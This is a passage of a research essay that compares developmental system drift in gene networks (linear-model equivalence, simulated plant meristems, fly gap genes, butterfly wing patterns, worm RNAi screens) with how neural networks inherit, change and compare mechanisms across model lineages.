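In this network, molecule 1 receives twice the input, molecule 2 represses it, and only molecule 1 contributes directly to the trait. The output is still e⁻ᵗ + e⁻²ᵗ. No experiment that varies the input and records the trait could tell the two networks apart, but deleting molecule 2 would:

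| Network | Output after a pulse | At t = 0 | At t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | e⁻ᵗ + e⁻²ᵗ | 2 | 0.50 |
| Rewired | e⁻ᵗ + e⁻²ᵗ | 2 | 0.50 |
| Original without molecule 2 | e⁻ᵗ | 1 | 0.37 |
| Rewired without molecule 2 | 2e⁻ᵗ | 2 | 0.74 |
| Rewired A and B with original C | e⁻ᵗ + 2e⁻²ᵗ | 3 | 0.64 |

At t = 1, the deletion lowers the original network's output by about a quarter and raises the rewired network's output by almost half. An experimenter would correctly conclude that molecule 2 promotes the trait in one species and inhibits it in the other.

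Both networks contain one process that decays at rate 1 and another that decays at rate 2, and they differ only in how the molecules carry these processes. In neural network terms, one could reasonably say that they run the same algorithm on different circuits. More generally, control theory calls a linear system minimal if it has the fewest components that could produce its response, and any two minimal linear systems with the same response differ only by the choice of V. The response of a minimal linear system therefore fixes its decay rates, but not which components are responsible for them.

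Schiffman and Ralph calculate that a typical network of n molecules can change in at least n² independent directions without altering its response, so a network of 10 molecules has at least 100 such directions. Even if B and C cannot change, the number still grows with the square of the network's size. Networks that are larger than minimal can change in even more ways, because they contain parts that no input reaches or that never affect the output. These parts can change without any visible effect while conditions stay the same. If a previously constant part of the environment begins to vary, it may reach a part of the network that no input reached before, and two species that had always looked alike may then respond differently.

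Consecutive linear layers in a neural network can also change without affecting the output, if one layer's weights are multiplied by V and the next layer's by V⁻¹. But most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, so most choices of V would alter the output. Real gene networks are also nonlinear, for example because a gene's activity cannot rise without limit. Schiffman and Ralph expect the result to hold approximately, because most nonlinear systems behave almost linearly when the changes are small, but they leave open how well it applies to real networks.

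### Hybrids between equivalent mechanisms

The last row of the table shows that combining parts of two equivalent networks can change the output. The rewired A and B work with the rewired C, but with the original C the output starts at 3 instead of 2. Each part comes from a working network, but the combination fails because the rewired parts changed together.

Schiffman and Ralph use this drift to explain how two populations could become separate species without any difference in their traits. If the populations drift to different but equivalent networks, their hybrid offspring may not develop properly. In the model, a first-generation hybrid inherits one complete network from each parent, and each of its coefficients is the average of the two. A second-generation hybrid can inherit some coefficients entirely from one population and some entirely from the other. If the distance between the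 parents' networks is ε, the error in the trait grows roughly as ε² in the first generation and as ε in the second. Small differences therefore do much more harm in the second generation, which fits the observation that hybrids often break down in that generation.

In the two-molecule example, the average of the original and rewired networks works perfectly because all the networks on a straight line between them are equivalent too. Usually, though, the set of equivalent networks is curved, and the average falls outside it. Schiffman and Ralph illustrate this with a two-gene oscillator. Gene 2 activates gene 1, gene 1 represses gene 2, and the activity of gene 1 rises and falls as sin t + cos t. In an equivalent version, gene 2 represses gene 1, gene 1 activates gene 2, and each gene also acts on itself. Averaging the two versions cancels the effects of gene 2 on gene 1, which leaves gene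 1 activating itself. Its activity then grows as eᵗ instead of oscillating. These two networks probably differ more than those of recently separated populations would, but Schiffman and Ralph found a milder form of the same failure between more similar networks.

Schiffman and Ralph also estimate how fast neutral drift could make hybrids less fit. Over t generations, chance moves the average of an unconstrained trait by a random amount with variance tV/Nₑ. V is the heritable variation within the population, and Nₑ is its effective size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have the same influence. Hybrids should therefore become substantially less fit after some multiple of Nₑ generations. The process is fastest in small populations with a lot of variation, although small populations tend to vary less. Schiffman and Ralph infer from studies of humans, baboons and flycatchers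 that the strengths of regulation differ by at least a few per cent between individuals.

Real hybrids provide some support for this, since they can have abnormal gene activity even when both parent species have the same normal pattern. But Schiffman and Ralph acknowledge that earlier simulations gave only equivocal support for speciation by neutral drift alone, and that most pairs of laboratory populations could still interbreed after experimenters forced populations through periods of very small size. Selection for robustness could also slow or even stop drift by confining a population to the equivalent networks that mutations damage least.

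### Neutral paths through genotype space

Many different mechanisms can produce the same trait, but evolution cannot necessarily get from one to another. Biologists picture this problem using a genotype space, which contains every possible genotype and places those that differ by a single mutation next to each other. A neutral path is a chain of neighbours that all produce the same trait. If such paths extend far through the space, a species can change its mechanism completely in small harmless steps, but drift cannot go far if the genotypes that produce the trait form isolated groups.

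In simple systems, neutral paths, which are series of mutations that leave the result unchanged, are long. Very different RNA sequences fold into the same shape, and chains of single mutations connect many of them. Researchers disagree about how long these paths are for complex traits. Van der Jagt and colleagues cite a study of three-gene networks in which the solutions for producing a stripe fell into a few disconnected regions, each with a distinct mechanism. They also cite simulations of body shape in which complex forms were rare and mutations often simplified them, which suggested that neutral paths are short.

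To test this, they simulated the evolution of the shoot apical meristem, the group of stem cells at a plant's growing tip. Each genome is a string of genes with binding sites in front of them that determine which proteins turn a gene up or down. The genome controls gene activity in a tissue of 130 cells. Fitness runs from 0 to 100 and depends on whether two of the 14 genes are active in the right cells and inactive elsewhere. Fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce, and mutations can add, delete, duplicate or alter genes and binding sites.

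Van der Jagt and colleagues ran 20 populations of 1,000 individuals for 50,000 generations, and 15 of the populations reached a fitness of at least 75. Most regulatory links in the successful lineages lasted a few hundred to a few thousand generations, but some lasted more than 5,000, and the researchers called these conserved. A few of these may have survived by luck, because the longest-lived link in a control run with random reproduction and no selection lasted 7,100 generations.

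The evolved networks were robust in some places and fragile in others. Among 10,000 offspring of one very fit individual, 2,497 carried mutations. Most of these were almost as fit as their parent, a smaller group had fitness near zero, and few were in between.

The researchers then chose the eight populations with the highest fitness, made five copies of each and let the copies evolve separately for another 50,000 generations, much as a developer might continue training several networks from one checkpoint. They excluded two of the eight because their fitness was still rising noticeably, which left 30 lineages. The complete networks diverged quickly, mostly through changes in parts with little or no function. The conserved links also diverged, but more slowly. Sister lineages became as different from one another as each was from their common ancestor, so they were not all converging on the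 same improved design.

An important link can disappear. In the common ancestor of one set of copies, gene 0 activated gene 8. By generation 100,000, once the researchers had removed the parts of each network that fitness did not require, gene 0 still activated gene 8 in two of the five lineages. Gene 1 activated it instead in two others, and gene 5 did in the last.

To see how gene 5 took over, van der Jagt and colleagues removed the link from gene 0 to gene 8 at successive points in the lineage's history and measured how much fitness fell. The loss was large throughout the first 60,000 generations. Then a link from gene 5 to gene 8 appeared, and removing the old link reduced fitness much less. The old link later disappeared without a significant loss of fitness, which completed the neutral route. The same deletion could therefore have shown the link to be essential at one time and dispensable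 at another, although the trait had not changed.

The replacement does not have to closely match the original. Gene 12, one of the two genes under selection, came under the control of gene 8 instead of gene 4. Genes 4 and 8 are active in different patterns, but both are active near the centre of the tissue, where gene 12 needed the signal. Conserved links were no more likely than other links to change at duplicated genes, although biologists often assume that redundancy begins with gene duplication. Some genes not under direct selection kept their patterns of activity, while others changed a great deal.

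### Hidden selection and the plant data

Reviewers of the preprint, *Ubiquitous systems drift in the evolution of development*, doubted that this divergence was neutral. One noticed that fitness kept rising slowly in all the copied populations. Gene activity in the model is noisy and the arrangement of cells varies, so the same genome can score differently each time it develops. Selection could therefore have been favouring networks that were less affected by noise, or whose offspring were less affected by mutations. The networks would then have diverged because they were improving in a way that the target pattern did not show.

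Van der Jagt and colleagues responded by running simulations without noise in gene activity. The networks still diverged after fitness had levelled off, so selection for resistance to noise is not necessary for drift, though it may have contributed in the original runs. Removing noise does not remove selection for resistance to mutations, and the evidence about its role in drift is less direct. Resistance to mutations rose and fell over time in both sets of simulations, with no consistent increase.

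The same reviewer suspected that the model made drift too easy, because only 2 of its 14 genes were under direct selection. The researchers reduced the other 12 genes to 6, and the networks still diverged. In their reply, they also planned to double the number of genes under selection, which would have tested the objection more directly, but the published paper includes no such runs. Another reviewer defended the larger network, pointing out that the three-gene models common in this field may rule out drift artificially. It isn't clear which kind of model is closer to a real plant. The simulations therefore show that long neutral paths are possible in a fairly complex system, but not how common they are in nature.

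The researchers looked for the same pattern in six species of flowering plant, four of them closely related. As a rough guide to how each gene is controlled, they used conserved non-coding sequences, which are stretches of DNA near a gene that encode no protein but have stayed similar across species. For the *SEPALLATA* genes, which help specify the parts of a flower, they counted 1,658 of these sequences. Only 3 were present in all six species, while 366 were shared within the cabbage family, which includes the four close relatives. One of the four, *Capsella rubella*, had lost 104 that the other three still had.

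They then compared these sequences with gene activity in different organs. Pairs of genes that shared any of the sequences rarely had very different activity. Pairs that shared none ranged from very different to very similar in activity, and the researchers take the similar ones as evidence of drift. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that changes in the sequences do not correlate with changes in activity, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that pairs with shared sequences rarely had very different activity.

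The plant data are weaker evidence than the simulations. Conserved sequences are not always control sites, and similar average activity across a whole organ does not guarantee that the organ develops in the same way. Many of the pairs with no sequences in common may also be duplicates of one ancestral gene, such as *SEP3* and *SEP4*, rather than the same gene in two species. Duplicates tended to have different sequences, while the same gene mostly kept the same sequences across species. Similar activity in two duplicates would show that different control DNA can produce similar activity, but not that one trait drifted between species.

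### Measured compensation in fly embryos

Researchers have measured compensation in real embryos by studying the gap genes of the fruit fly and the scuttle fly, mentioned earlier as a mixed case of drift. These genes divide the early embryo into broad regions, guided by proteins whose distribution depends on what the mother supplies. In *Quantitative system drift compensates for altered maternal inputs*, Wotton, Jiménez-Guri and colleagues (2015) measured the genes' activity in 367 scuttle fly embryos and compared it with similar measurements from the fruit fly.

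Maternal RNA from two genes differs between the flies. *Bicoid* messenger RNA, which is concentrated at the front of the egg, extends about twice as far back in the scuttle fly as in the fruit fly, and the scuttle fly's mother supplies no *caudal* RNA. As a result, the regions of gap gene activity first appear further back in the scuttle fly. Those in the rear half also start moving forward later, but then move faster and catch up before the embryo begins to fold.

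The edge of one region where the gene *hunchback* is active stays at about 45% of the embryo's length from the front in the fruit fly, but moves from 52% to 41% in the scuttle fly. Wotton and colleagues studied what controls such movements by using RNA interference to reduce the activity of chosen genes. Gap genes repress one another, and the researchers found the same kinds of interaction in both species but with different strengths. They called this "quantitative system drift".

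A difference in strength can change what a gene appears to do. In the scuttle fly, reducing either *Krüppel* or *knirps* lets *hunchback* activity spread backwards. In the fruit fly, the edge of *hunchback* activity moves only if both genes are missing, because either gene alone can hold it in place. An experimenter who disabled only *Krüppel* might conclude that it helps position this edge in the scuttle fly but not in the fruit fly.

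*Shift happens* (Jaeger, 2018) reviews computer models fitted to the measurements from both species. The models reproduce the compensation and show that the altered interaction strengths are enough to explain it. In several cases, they also show weaker repression in the scuttle fly, although experiments had suggested it was stronger because reducing a gap gene often had a clearer effect on its neighbours there. Weak repression lets neighbouring regions overlap more, so the genes act on each other in more cells and their total effect is larger. The size of the effect in such an experiment therefore depends on both the strength of an interaction and how widely the two genes are active together.

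Some parts of a gene network seem freer to drift than others. *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network* divides the fruit fly's gap gene network into three overlapping subcircuits, each of which controls a different stretch of the embryo. All three have the same pattern of connections, which can behave like a switch or an oscillator depending on how strong the connections are. Jaeger reports that the subcircuits differ in how sensitive they are to evolutionary change. An estimate of how far the whole network has drifted could therefore be a poor guide to any one part.

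The gap genes are a clear case of compensation, but some steps of the compensatory route remain unconfirmed. Nobody has shown that selection on some other trait changed what the mothers supply. Comparing two living species also cannot show whether the maternal supply changed first and the gap genes adjusted afterwards, or the two changed together in small steps.

Similar offsetting occurs inside single cells. *Evolution of mitotic spindle behavior during the first asymmetric embryonic division* examines how nematode embryos position the spindle, the structure that separates the chromosomes when a cell divides. The spindle's movements differ between species and combine in different ways, yet the embryo still divides into two unequal cells in each. By McColgan and DiFrisco's definition, these differences are a sign of developmental system drift, while the drift itself would be only the genetic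 changes that cause them.

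## First step: establish how the networks are related and what is being compared

Both routes to drift begin with a trait that two lineages inherited from one ancestor. A researcher asking whether two neural networks share a mechanism therefore first needs to know whether the networks have a common ancestor, and whether that ancestor already showed the behavior being studied. The researcher also has to decide at what level of detail to compare the mechanisms.

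### Homology, convergence and butterfly wings

McColgan and DiFrisco restrict drift to homologous traits. If two lineages inherited a trait from a common ancestor, a difference in its genes means at least one lineage has changed since they separated. If they acquired the trait independently, they started from different places, so different genes are unsurprising. Biologists recognise homology by a structure's position in the body and by detailed similarities that are unlikely to have evolved twice. Homologous structures can differ in size, shape and function. For example, a bat's wing and a human arm are homologous as forelimbs.

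*Heliconius* butterflies show why the distinction matters. Several toxic species have evolved the same warning colours, so a bird that has learned to avoid one will avoid the others. In Panama, *H. erato* and *H. melpomene* both have a red band across a black forewing, but their lineages separated about 11 million years ago and evolved the pattern independently.

In *Interplay between Developmental Flexibility and Determinism* (2019), Concha, Wallbank and colleagues disabled the gene *WntA* in 12 *Heliconius* species, including three pairs of mimics. If both members of a pair used the gene in the same way, their wing patterns should still have matched afterwards, but no pair's did. Red spread across much of the inner forewing in *H. erato* but over a far smaller area in *H. melpomene*, where a small patch also turned from black to yellow.

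The DNA that controls the wing genes differs too. *High level of novelty under the hood of convergent evolution*, by Van Belleghem, Ruggieri and colleagues, mapped the stretches of DNA that are accessible to regulatory proteins in developing wings. The two species shared only 3.3% of the stretches whose accessibility varied between parts of the forewing. One control element near *optix*, a gene needed for red scales, exists only in the *H. erato* lineage. Disabling it turned red scales in the forewing band yellow, yet *H. melpomene* makes the same red band without any matching DNA.

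Van Belleghem and colleagues attribute such differences partly to developmental drift. McColgan and DiFrisco apply the term more strictly. They count the divergence in *optix* regulation as drift because *optix* is homologous in the two species and contributes to red colour in both. They exclude the genetic differences behind the colour patterns, since the patterns themselves are convergent. The same pair of butterflies can therefore show drift in one trait and convergence in another.

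A shared mechanism does not prove shared descent either. In *Genetic parallelism underpins convergent mimicry coloration in Lepidoptera*, Ben Chehida, van der Heijden and colleagues (2026) studied four species from another group of butterflies, in which only some populations have a yellow forewing band. In all four, the DNA variants most closely associated with the band lie at a similar position in the gene *ivory*, but the sequences there show no clear common origin. Colour differences in a moth, whose lineage separated from the butterflies' about 120 million years ago, also map to a region containing *ivory*. Evolution seems to have reused the same gene many times.

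Species can also match because they have interbred. Ben Chehida and colleagues note that very closely related *Heliconius* species have often acquired the same gene variants by hybridising, although they found little sign of this in the butterflies they studied. In *Deep Convergence, Shared Ancestry, and Evolutionary Novelty*, Morris, Hanly and colleagues (2020) therefore distinguish three ways similar traits can arise: through different genetic pathways, through similar mutations that occur independently, and through shared ancestry.

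### What one network can inherit from another

Applied to neural networks, the biological distinction suggests asking what one network took from another. It could be the weights, the training data, the design (the architecture and training procedure) or only the behaviour. The following classification is an inference from the biology:

| Relation | Weights | Training data | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
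| Later checkpoint of one run | Inherited | Same source, continued | Same |
| Fine-tuned descendant | Inherited, then adjusted | New data added | Usually the same |
| Two branches from one checkpoint | Both inherit the checkpoint's | Shared up to the split | Usually the same |
| Distilled student | Usually not from the teacher | Includes the teacher's outputs | May differ |
| New version trained from scratch | Not inherited | Often overlaps | Often similar |
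| Same recipe, another random seed | Not inherited | Same | Same |
| Different architecture | Not inherited | May overlap | Different |

Fine-tuning trains an existing network further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Distillation trains a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network. A random seed is the number a computer uses to generate a network's initial weights, so networks with different seeds start from different weights.

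Only the first three relations provide the common ancestor that drift requires. They also let us match parts between networks by their origin. Attention head 2 of layer 4 in a fine-tuned model began as head 2 of layer 4 in its parent, but heads at the same position in Trott's separately trained models have no shared origin. The fine-tuned head may have changed its function during fine-tuning, so its position doesn't establish that it still does what the parent's head does.

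Even networks with a common ancestor can have convergent behaviour. Suppose two companies take the same base model, which answers every request, and each trains its copy to refuse dangerous ones. The two models inherited their components but acquired refusal separately, much as the butterflies inherited *optix* but evolved the red band separately. If the two models refuse by different mechanisms, the difference is not drift, because the base model had no refusal mechanism. A researcher who has the base model can check whether it refuses by giving it the same requests. Biologists can rarely test an ancestor this way. Kiontke and colleagues, for example, had to infer the vulva of an extinct ancestor from its living descendants.

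Distillation passes on behaviour without the mechanism. The student learns from the teacher's outputs and has no access to the teacher's internal activity unless the developer adds that to the training. Its resemblance to the teacher is therefore closer to mimicry than to inherited similarity. A network can also descend from one model and be distilled from another. For example, developers have trained Qwen models on the outputs of a DeepSeek model, producing networks whose weights descend from Qwen and whose behaviour is partly copied from DeepSeek. These networks may have inherited a mechanism they share with Qwen, but any mechanism they share with DeepSeek needs another explanation.

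Two networks trained the same way with different seeds differ only in their starting weights. If they learn the same mechanism, as researchers have sometimes found, the data and design presumably favour it, much as something about wing development seems to favour *ivory*. A match between networks with different architectures is more surprising and suggests that the task itself favours the mechanism.

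A product's version number doesn't show how its network is related to the previous one. A developer could use the name "version 5" for a fine-tuned copy of version 4 or for a network trained from scratch. A fine-tuned copy starts with version 4's mechanism, so a researcher can ask whether training changed it. A network trained from scratch never had that mechanism, though it may have learned a similar one. If version 5's training data include text written by version 4, version 5 also learned partly from version 4.

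### Family trees and what they record

The best evidence of descent is a record of how the developer made the model. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lets them name the parent of each model they upload. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these entries to build family trees from 1.86 million models. The family of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. The base model has 18 direct descendants, of which 5 are fine-tuned and 13 are quantised (their weights are stored with less numerical precision).

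Some models have more than one parent because a developer merged the weights of several networks. A branching tree cannot represent these merged models, which are the nearest counterpart to the hybrids that Schiffman and Ralph analysed. The trees also depend on what developers choose to report. The descriptions of two well-known models, Vicuna and Orca 2, list Llama as the source but omit the version.

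The "DNA" that Laufer and colleagues compare is a model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and intended task. They found that models in the same family have similar metadata. This is useful for studying how developers build on one another's work, but a shared licence is not evidence that two models share a circuit.

When no record exists, researchers can try to infer descent from what the models write. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts a formula that geneticists use to compare populations. It treats each model as a population, each prompt as a gene, and each possible next token as an allele, which is a variant of a gene. If P₁(a|g) is the probability that model 1 continues prompt g with token a, the similarity of two models is

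S = Σ P₁(a|g)P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where each sum covers all the prompts and tokens. The distance between the models is −ln S. Suppose there is one prompt, which the first model continues with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, while the second does so 60% and 40% of the time. Then S is 0.56/0.595, or about 0.94, and the distance is about 0.06. A tree-building program then places models with small distances on neighbouring branches.

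In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared whole answers. They gave 305 models 600 prompts, used another model to turn the meaning of each answer into a list of numbers, and compressed the lists into one short "DNA" vector per model. To test the method, they took 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs, which they assumed to be unrelated. On pairs held back for testing, a classifier using the vectors was right about 92% of the time, compared with 74% for one using *PhyloLM*'s distances. The vectors also placed Vicuna among the Llama base models and Orca 2 among the Llama chat models, which suggests where each came from.

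The method worked at least as well when the prompts were strings of random words. Such prompts have no correct answer, so two models that respond to them alike are probably not just solving the same problem equally well. Biologists similarly treat detailed, arbitrary similarities as good evidence of common origin. But a student network can copy its teacher's arbitrary behavior, and two networks can learn the same arbitrary behavior from the same data. Random pairs of models are a weak test of this, since few are likely to be separately trained networks with the same data or a teacher and student with unrelated weights.

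A tree built from behaviour cannot by itself distinguish descent from convergence. Both methods give two models a distance of zero if their outputs are the same, whatever produced them. They would therefore be unable to distinguish the original and rewired networks in Schiffman and Ralph's linear model, which respond identically to every input. Wu and colleagues define "DNA" so that models with similar functions must have similar vectors, which makes it closer to a biological trait than to a gene.

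Tree-building programs also connect any models they are given, whether or not one descends from another. Wu and colleagues' tree joins Flan-T5 to Llama, although these have different architectures and Llama did not inherit Flan-T5's weights. The branch between them represents a difference in behaviour. Branch length is a poor measure of the amount of training. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 10 mathematics problems, its vector moved 0.69 units, while 10,000 problems moved it 0.80.

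Different measures of behaviour can also disagree about which models are alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared *PhyloLM*'s distance with the paper's own measure in 30 models. After controlling for the paper's measure, *PhyloLM*'s distance added almost nothing to predictions of which models would fail together (partial correlation 0.026, with a 95% interval that included zero).

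If the weights are available, they give more direct evidence of how the networks are related. Two networks that started from different random weights are unlikely to have closely matching weights in the same positions, while a lightly fine-tuned model should still resemble its parent. Wu and colleagues point out that methods that compare weights often depend on the networks' structure, which makes them hard to use across different designs. A convincing match establishes that the networks are related by descent, but the researcher still has to find out whether the mechanism has changed.

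### The segmentation clock and levels of description

The vertebrate segmentation clock, the earlier example of qualitative drift, shows how much a comparison depends on the level of description. The tissue that will form the backbone divides into blocks called somites, one after another. The clock's rhythm and a chemical signal that moves along the body together determine where each new boundary forms.

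McColgan and DiFrisco regard the backbone, the somites and the process that forms them as homologous in the mouse, chicken and zebrafish, although only the counterparts of *Hes1* and *Hes5* cycle in all three. *The vertebrate Embryo Clock* says that the oscillation of the signalling pathways is conserved, but the oscillating genes differ. This may be because many proteins work in groups. If a group needs all its members, producing any one of them rhythmically is enough to make the whole group's activity rhythmic, and evolution can change which member is produced this way.

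Some of the mismatch is probably measurement error. Two rounds of measurement in mouse embryos produced 322 and 764 candidate genes, and only 64 appeared on both lists. *Comparison between Timelines of Transcriptional Regulation* later timed the genes' activity more precisely and could confirm only *Hes5* as cycling in all three species, because the data for the zebrafish counterpart of *Hes1* were too noisy. It also found several more genes that cycle in both the mouse and the chicken. The number of shared genes is therefore uncertain, but the later work also found that most of the cycling genes differ between species.

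Higher levels of description are not always more conserved than lower ones. McColgan and DiFrisco note that many insect segments have kept their identities while the process that forms them has changed. Some insects form their segments one after another, and others form them all at once. Biologists therefore cannot assume that a conserved structure is formed by a conserved process.

Neural networks can be described at four comparable levels. The refusal mechanism in this table is imaginary:

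| Level in a network | Example | Rough counterpart in the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model refuses dangerous requests | Somites form in a regular row |
| Algorithm | It detects danger, stores the result and uses it to choose a refusal | A rhythm and a moving signal set the boundaries |
| Circuit | Certain heads and neurons, with their connections, carry out these steps | Genes of the Notch, FGF and Wnt pathways interact |
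| Component | Head 2 of layer 4 detects danger | One particular gene cycles |

The columns do not match exactly, because a signalling pathway is a looser grouping than a circuit. But for both, a claim that two mechanisms are the same has to specify the level of comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for example, found circuits for copying that differed in structure but had largely interchangeable parts.

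Which level matters depends on what the researcher wants to do. A monitor that reads the output of one head works only if that head keeps its function. A prediction that the model will miss disguised dangerous requests may hold as long as the algorithm is the same, since any circuit that detects danger from certain words could make the same mistake. If the mechanism is described too loosely, the comparison is worthless, because any two models that refuse dangerous requests "turn a request into a refusal". The researcher should choose a description specific enough that an experiment could prove it wrong.

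### Objections to the analogy

The most obvious objection is that each step of gradient descent changes the weights in a direction calculated to reduce the error, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) compares training to selection among the patterns present in the random initial weights, with no process for generating new variation later.

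This objection rules out simple predictions from neutral evolution. If moving the weights in some direction leaves every output unchanged, the gradient has no component in that direction, so gradient descent does not push the network that way. Other parts of training can, such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Neutral change is therefore possible in networks, but biological estimates of its speed do not apply.

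Directed training also makes convergence more likely, so a shared mechanism is weaker evidence of descent. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves that a language model makes more errors than necessary if it treats two situations as the same when the training text continues differently in them. If the text never distinguishes them, merging them adds no errors. Two ideal models trained on the same text must therefore preserve the same distinctions, but they could do so with different circuits. The theorem describes the best possible predictor and does not guarantee that training will find it.

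Despite this objection, many settings of the weights can still produce the same behaviour. Compensation is also still possible, and may even be easier in networks than in evolution. Gradient descent adjusts many weights at once to reduce a shared error, so it can change one layer and offset the effect in another during the same step. In evolution, the compensating mutation often comes later.

Another objection is that networks do not form a breeding population. Dalla Riva applies evolutionary dynamics to model lineages only under explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection. Without a population, there is no effective population size, no gene variant that spreads by chance, and no basis for predicting that small populations drift faster. *PhyloLM* calls a model a population, but only in the sense that its possible outputs have a probability distribution. Schiffman and Ralph's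 predictions about successive generations of hybrids do not apply to networks either, though their warning about combining parts of different mechanisms does apply to merged models. A researcher can still compare two descendants with their common ancestor, because this requires only a record of what each inherited.

Weights also determine what a network does more directly than a genome determines a body. As Erden and Faltings explain, a genome is less a blueprint of the body than a control on processes in cells, which respond to one another as the embryo grows. In a developing limb, for instance, muscles and other tissues arrange themselves around the bones, so a change in the skeleton does not require a matching mutation for every tissue. A trained network's weights directly determine the computation it performs on each input, with no comparable stage of growth in between.

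An argument that relies on how embryos grow or correct themselves therefore cannot simply be transferred to neural networks. Training is sometimes compared to embryonic development, as in Olah's note, but in the comparison with drift it corresponds to evolution, because it changes the inherited weights. The remaining parallel is that in both gene networks and neural networks, the strengths of many connections jointly determine an output, and different strengths can produce the same output. This similarity is mathematical, so it does not depend on whether anything grows.

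Finally, developers deliberately change how models behave, for example to make a new model refuse more requests, write better code or sound friendlier. If a behaviour has changed, a new mechanism for it is not evidence of drift. The researcher first has to show that the old and new models behave alike on the inputs in question. A similar overall score is not enough, because two models can reach it by succeeding on different inputs.

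Deliberate changes also make it unsafe to estimate divergence from the number of steps in a family tree. If random changes accumulated at a steady rate, one round of change would separate a parent and child and two would separate siblings, so siblings would be less alike. Laufer and colleagues found the opposite in metadata such as licences and languages, where fine-tuned siblings were more alike on average than parents and children. They infer that changes are fast and tend to go in the same direction. Circuits may not follow the same pattern, but the result shows how shared pressures can make such an estimate wrong.

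This last objection does not count against the compensatory route, because that route begins when selection changes one trait and disturbs another. Suppose a developer trains a model to write better code and also rewards it for refusing the same dangerous requests as before. If coding and refusal use some of the same components, training may alter those components to improve coding and adjust others to preserve refusal. If the analogy holds, an unchanged behaviour is most likely to acquire a new mechanism when it shares components with a behaviour the developer is trying to change.

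## Second step: intervene on both networks and rule out false differences

Knowing how two networks are related does not show how either one works. To find out whether related species share a mechanism, biologists observe the trait in both, disable the same gene in each, and then transplant genes or control DNA from one species to the other. Each stage has a rough counterpart in neural networks, though the pairing below is an inference, not an established protocol:

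| Stage | In animals | In neural networks | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Compare anatomy, cell divisions and gene activity | Compare outputs and internal activity on the same inputs | Whether the matching activity causes the behaviour |
| Disable | Silence or delete the same gene in both species | Ablate or patch corresponding components | Whether the part does the same job in both |
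| Transplant | Put DNA from one species into the other | Feed one network's internal activity into the other | Whether the transplanted part produces its output in the same way |

Both worms lost the vulva in the *lin-39* mutants, but for different reasons, so the same result can come from different mechanisms. Different results can also mislead if the experimenter disabled a part more thoroughly in one species than in the other, or compared parts that do not correspond.

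### Silencing 1,333 genes in two worms

Verster, Ramani and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative RNAi Screens in C. elegans and C. briggsae Reveal the Impact*, found far more apparent differences than they could confirm. The two species diverged about 20 million years ago but look very similar, and their early embryos divide in nearly the same way. The researchers fed the worms bacteria that made double-stranded RNA, which silences a chosen gene, and looked for defects such as sterility, slow growth and death.

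The researchers began with 1,640 genes that cause a clear defect when silenced in *C. elegans*. Of these, 1,437 had a single clear counterpart in *C. briggsae*, and the researchers made the bacteria for 1,333. Two people compared the worms, and the team repeated the experiment whenever they saw a difference. A gene counted as different if at least three of the four observations showed a difference. About half of the genes tested, 679, appeared to differ. Further checks reduced this to 91, or about 7% of the genes tested.

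The researchers excluded most of the others because silencing was stronger in *C. briggsae*. This species cannot take up the RNA efficiently from its food, so they used a strain that carried a *C. elegans* gene for doing so. Silencing generally worked better in this strain than in *C. elegans*. A more severe defect in *C. briggsae* might therefore have occurred just because the treatment had silenced more of the gene, so the researchers set aside all 508 genes with a more severe effect in that species. They tested 111 of these genes in a *C. elegans* strain that is unusually sensitive to silencing, and 40 produced a more severe defect there too, which fits this explanation.

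Another 204 genes had a milder effect in *C. briggsae*. Stronger silencing could not explain these, but a piece of RNA that failed to work could. The researchers therefore targeted a different stretch of each gene where they could, and 91 still had a milder effect. They measured the silencing directly for eight of the 91 and found one false positive, a gene that the RNA had silenced less in *C. briggsae*. They estimate that 80–90% of the 91 differences are real. (The groups of 508 and 204 add up to 712, not 679, and the article does not explain the discrepancy.)

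Some of the 588 genes that dropped out reflect real differences. The researchers excluded the 508 because they could not interpret them, but they expect that many genes do matter more in *C. briggsae*. They also used an automated worm counter, which can detect smaller effects, to test 324 randomly chosen genes that were not among their hits. Of these, 57 affected the number of offspring differently in the two species. Partly on this basis, they estimate that more than 25% of the genes have diverged in function. This figure is less secure than the 7%, because the article does not say whether the 57 include genes with a stronger effect in *C. briggsae*, the kind of result the researchers excluded from the main screen.

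Neither percentage applies to the whole genome, because the screen left out the genes that cause no obvious defect when silenced, about 85% of those in *C. elegans*. In the commentary *The Same but Different*, Haag (2014) nevertheless calls the study possibly the largest comparison of gene function ever made. Unlike True and Haag, Verster and colleagues did not choose their cases for showing drift.

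### What transplants between species can show

Silencing a gene shows whether an animal needs it. If one species needs the gene more than another does, the gene itself or the genes it interacts with may have changed. Transplanting the gene between the species can help show which.

Verster and colleagues did this with *sac-1*, which *C. elegans* needs in order to grow to adulthood. They joined the protein-coding part of the gene from *C. elegans* or *C. briggsae* to the control DNA from either species, and put each combination into *C. elegans* mutants that lacked *sac-1*. Both coding parts rescued some of the worms with the *C. elegans* control DNA, but neither did with the *C. briggsae* control DNA. The difference therefore lies in where or when the gene is active.

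The gene *bli-5* gave a different result. Silencing it causes blisters in *C. elegans* but not in *C. briggsae*, so the two species depend on it differently. Yet the complete *C. briggsae* gene rescued *C. elegans* mutants as well as the *C. elegans* version did. Haag points out that such a result means the change lies outside the gene.

A transplant can also hide changes inside the transplanted piece. The fruit fly gene *even-skipped* is active in seven stripes across the embryo, and a separate control sequence produces the second stripe. In 1998, Ludwig, Patel and Kreitman took this sequence from several other *Drosophila* species, attached it to a gene whose activity is easy to see, and put both into *D. melanogaster*. Each version made the stripe in the right place, although its protein-binding sites had changed.

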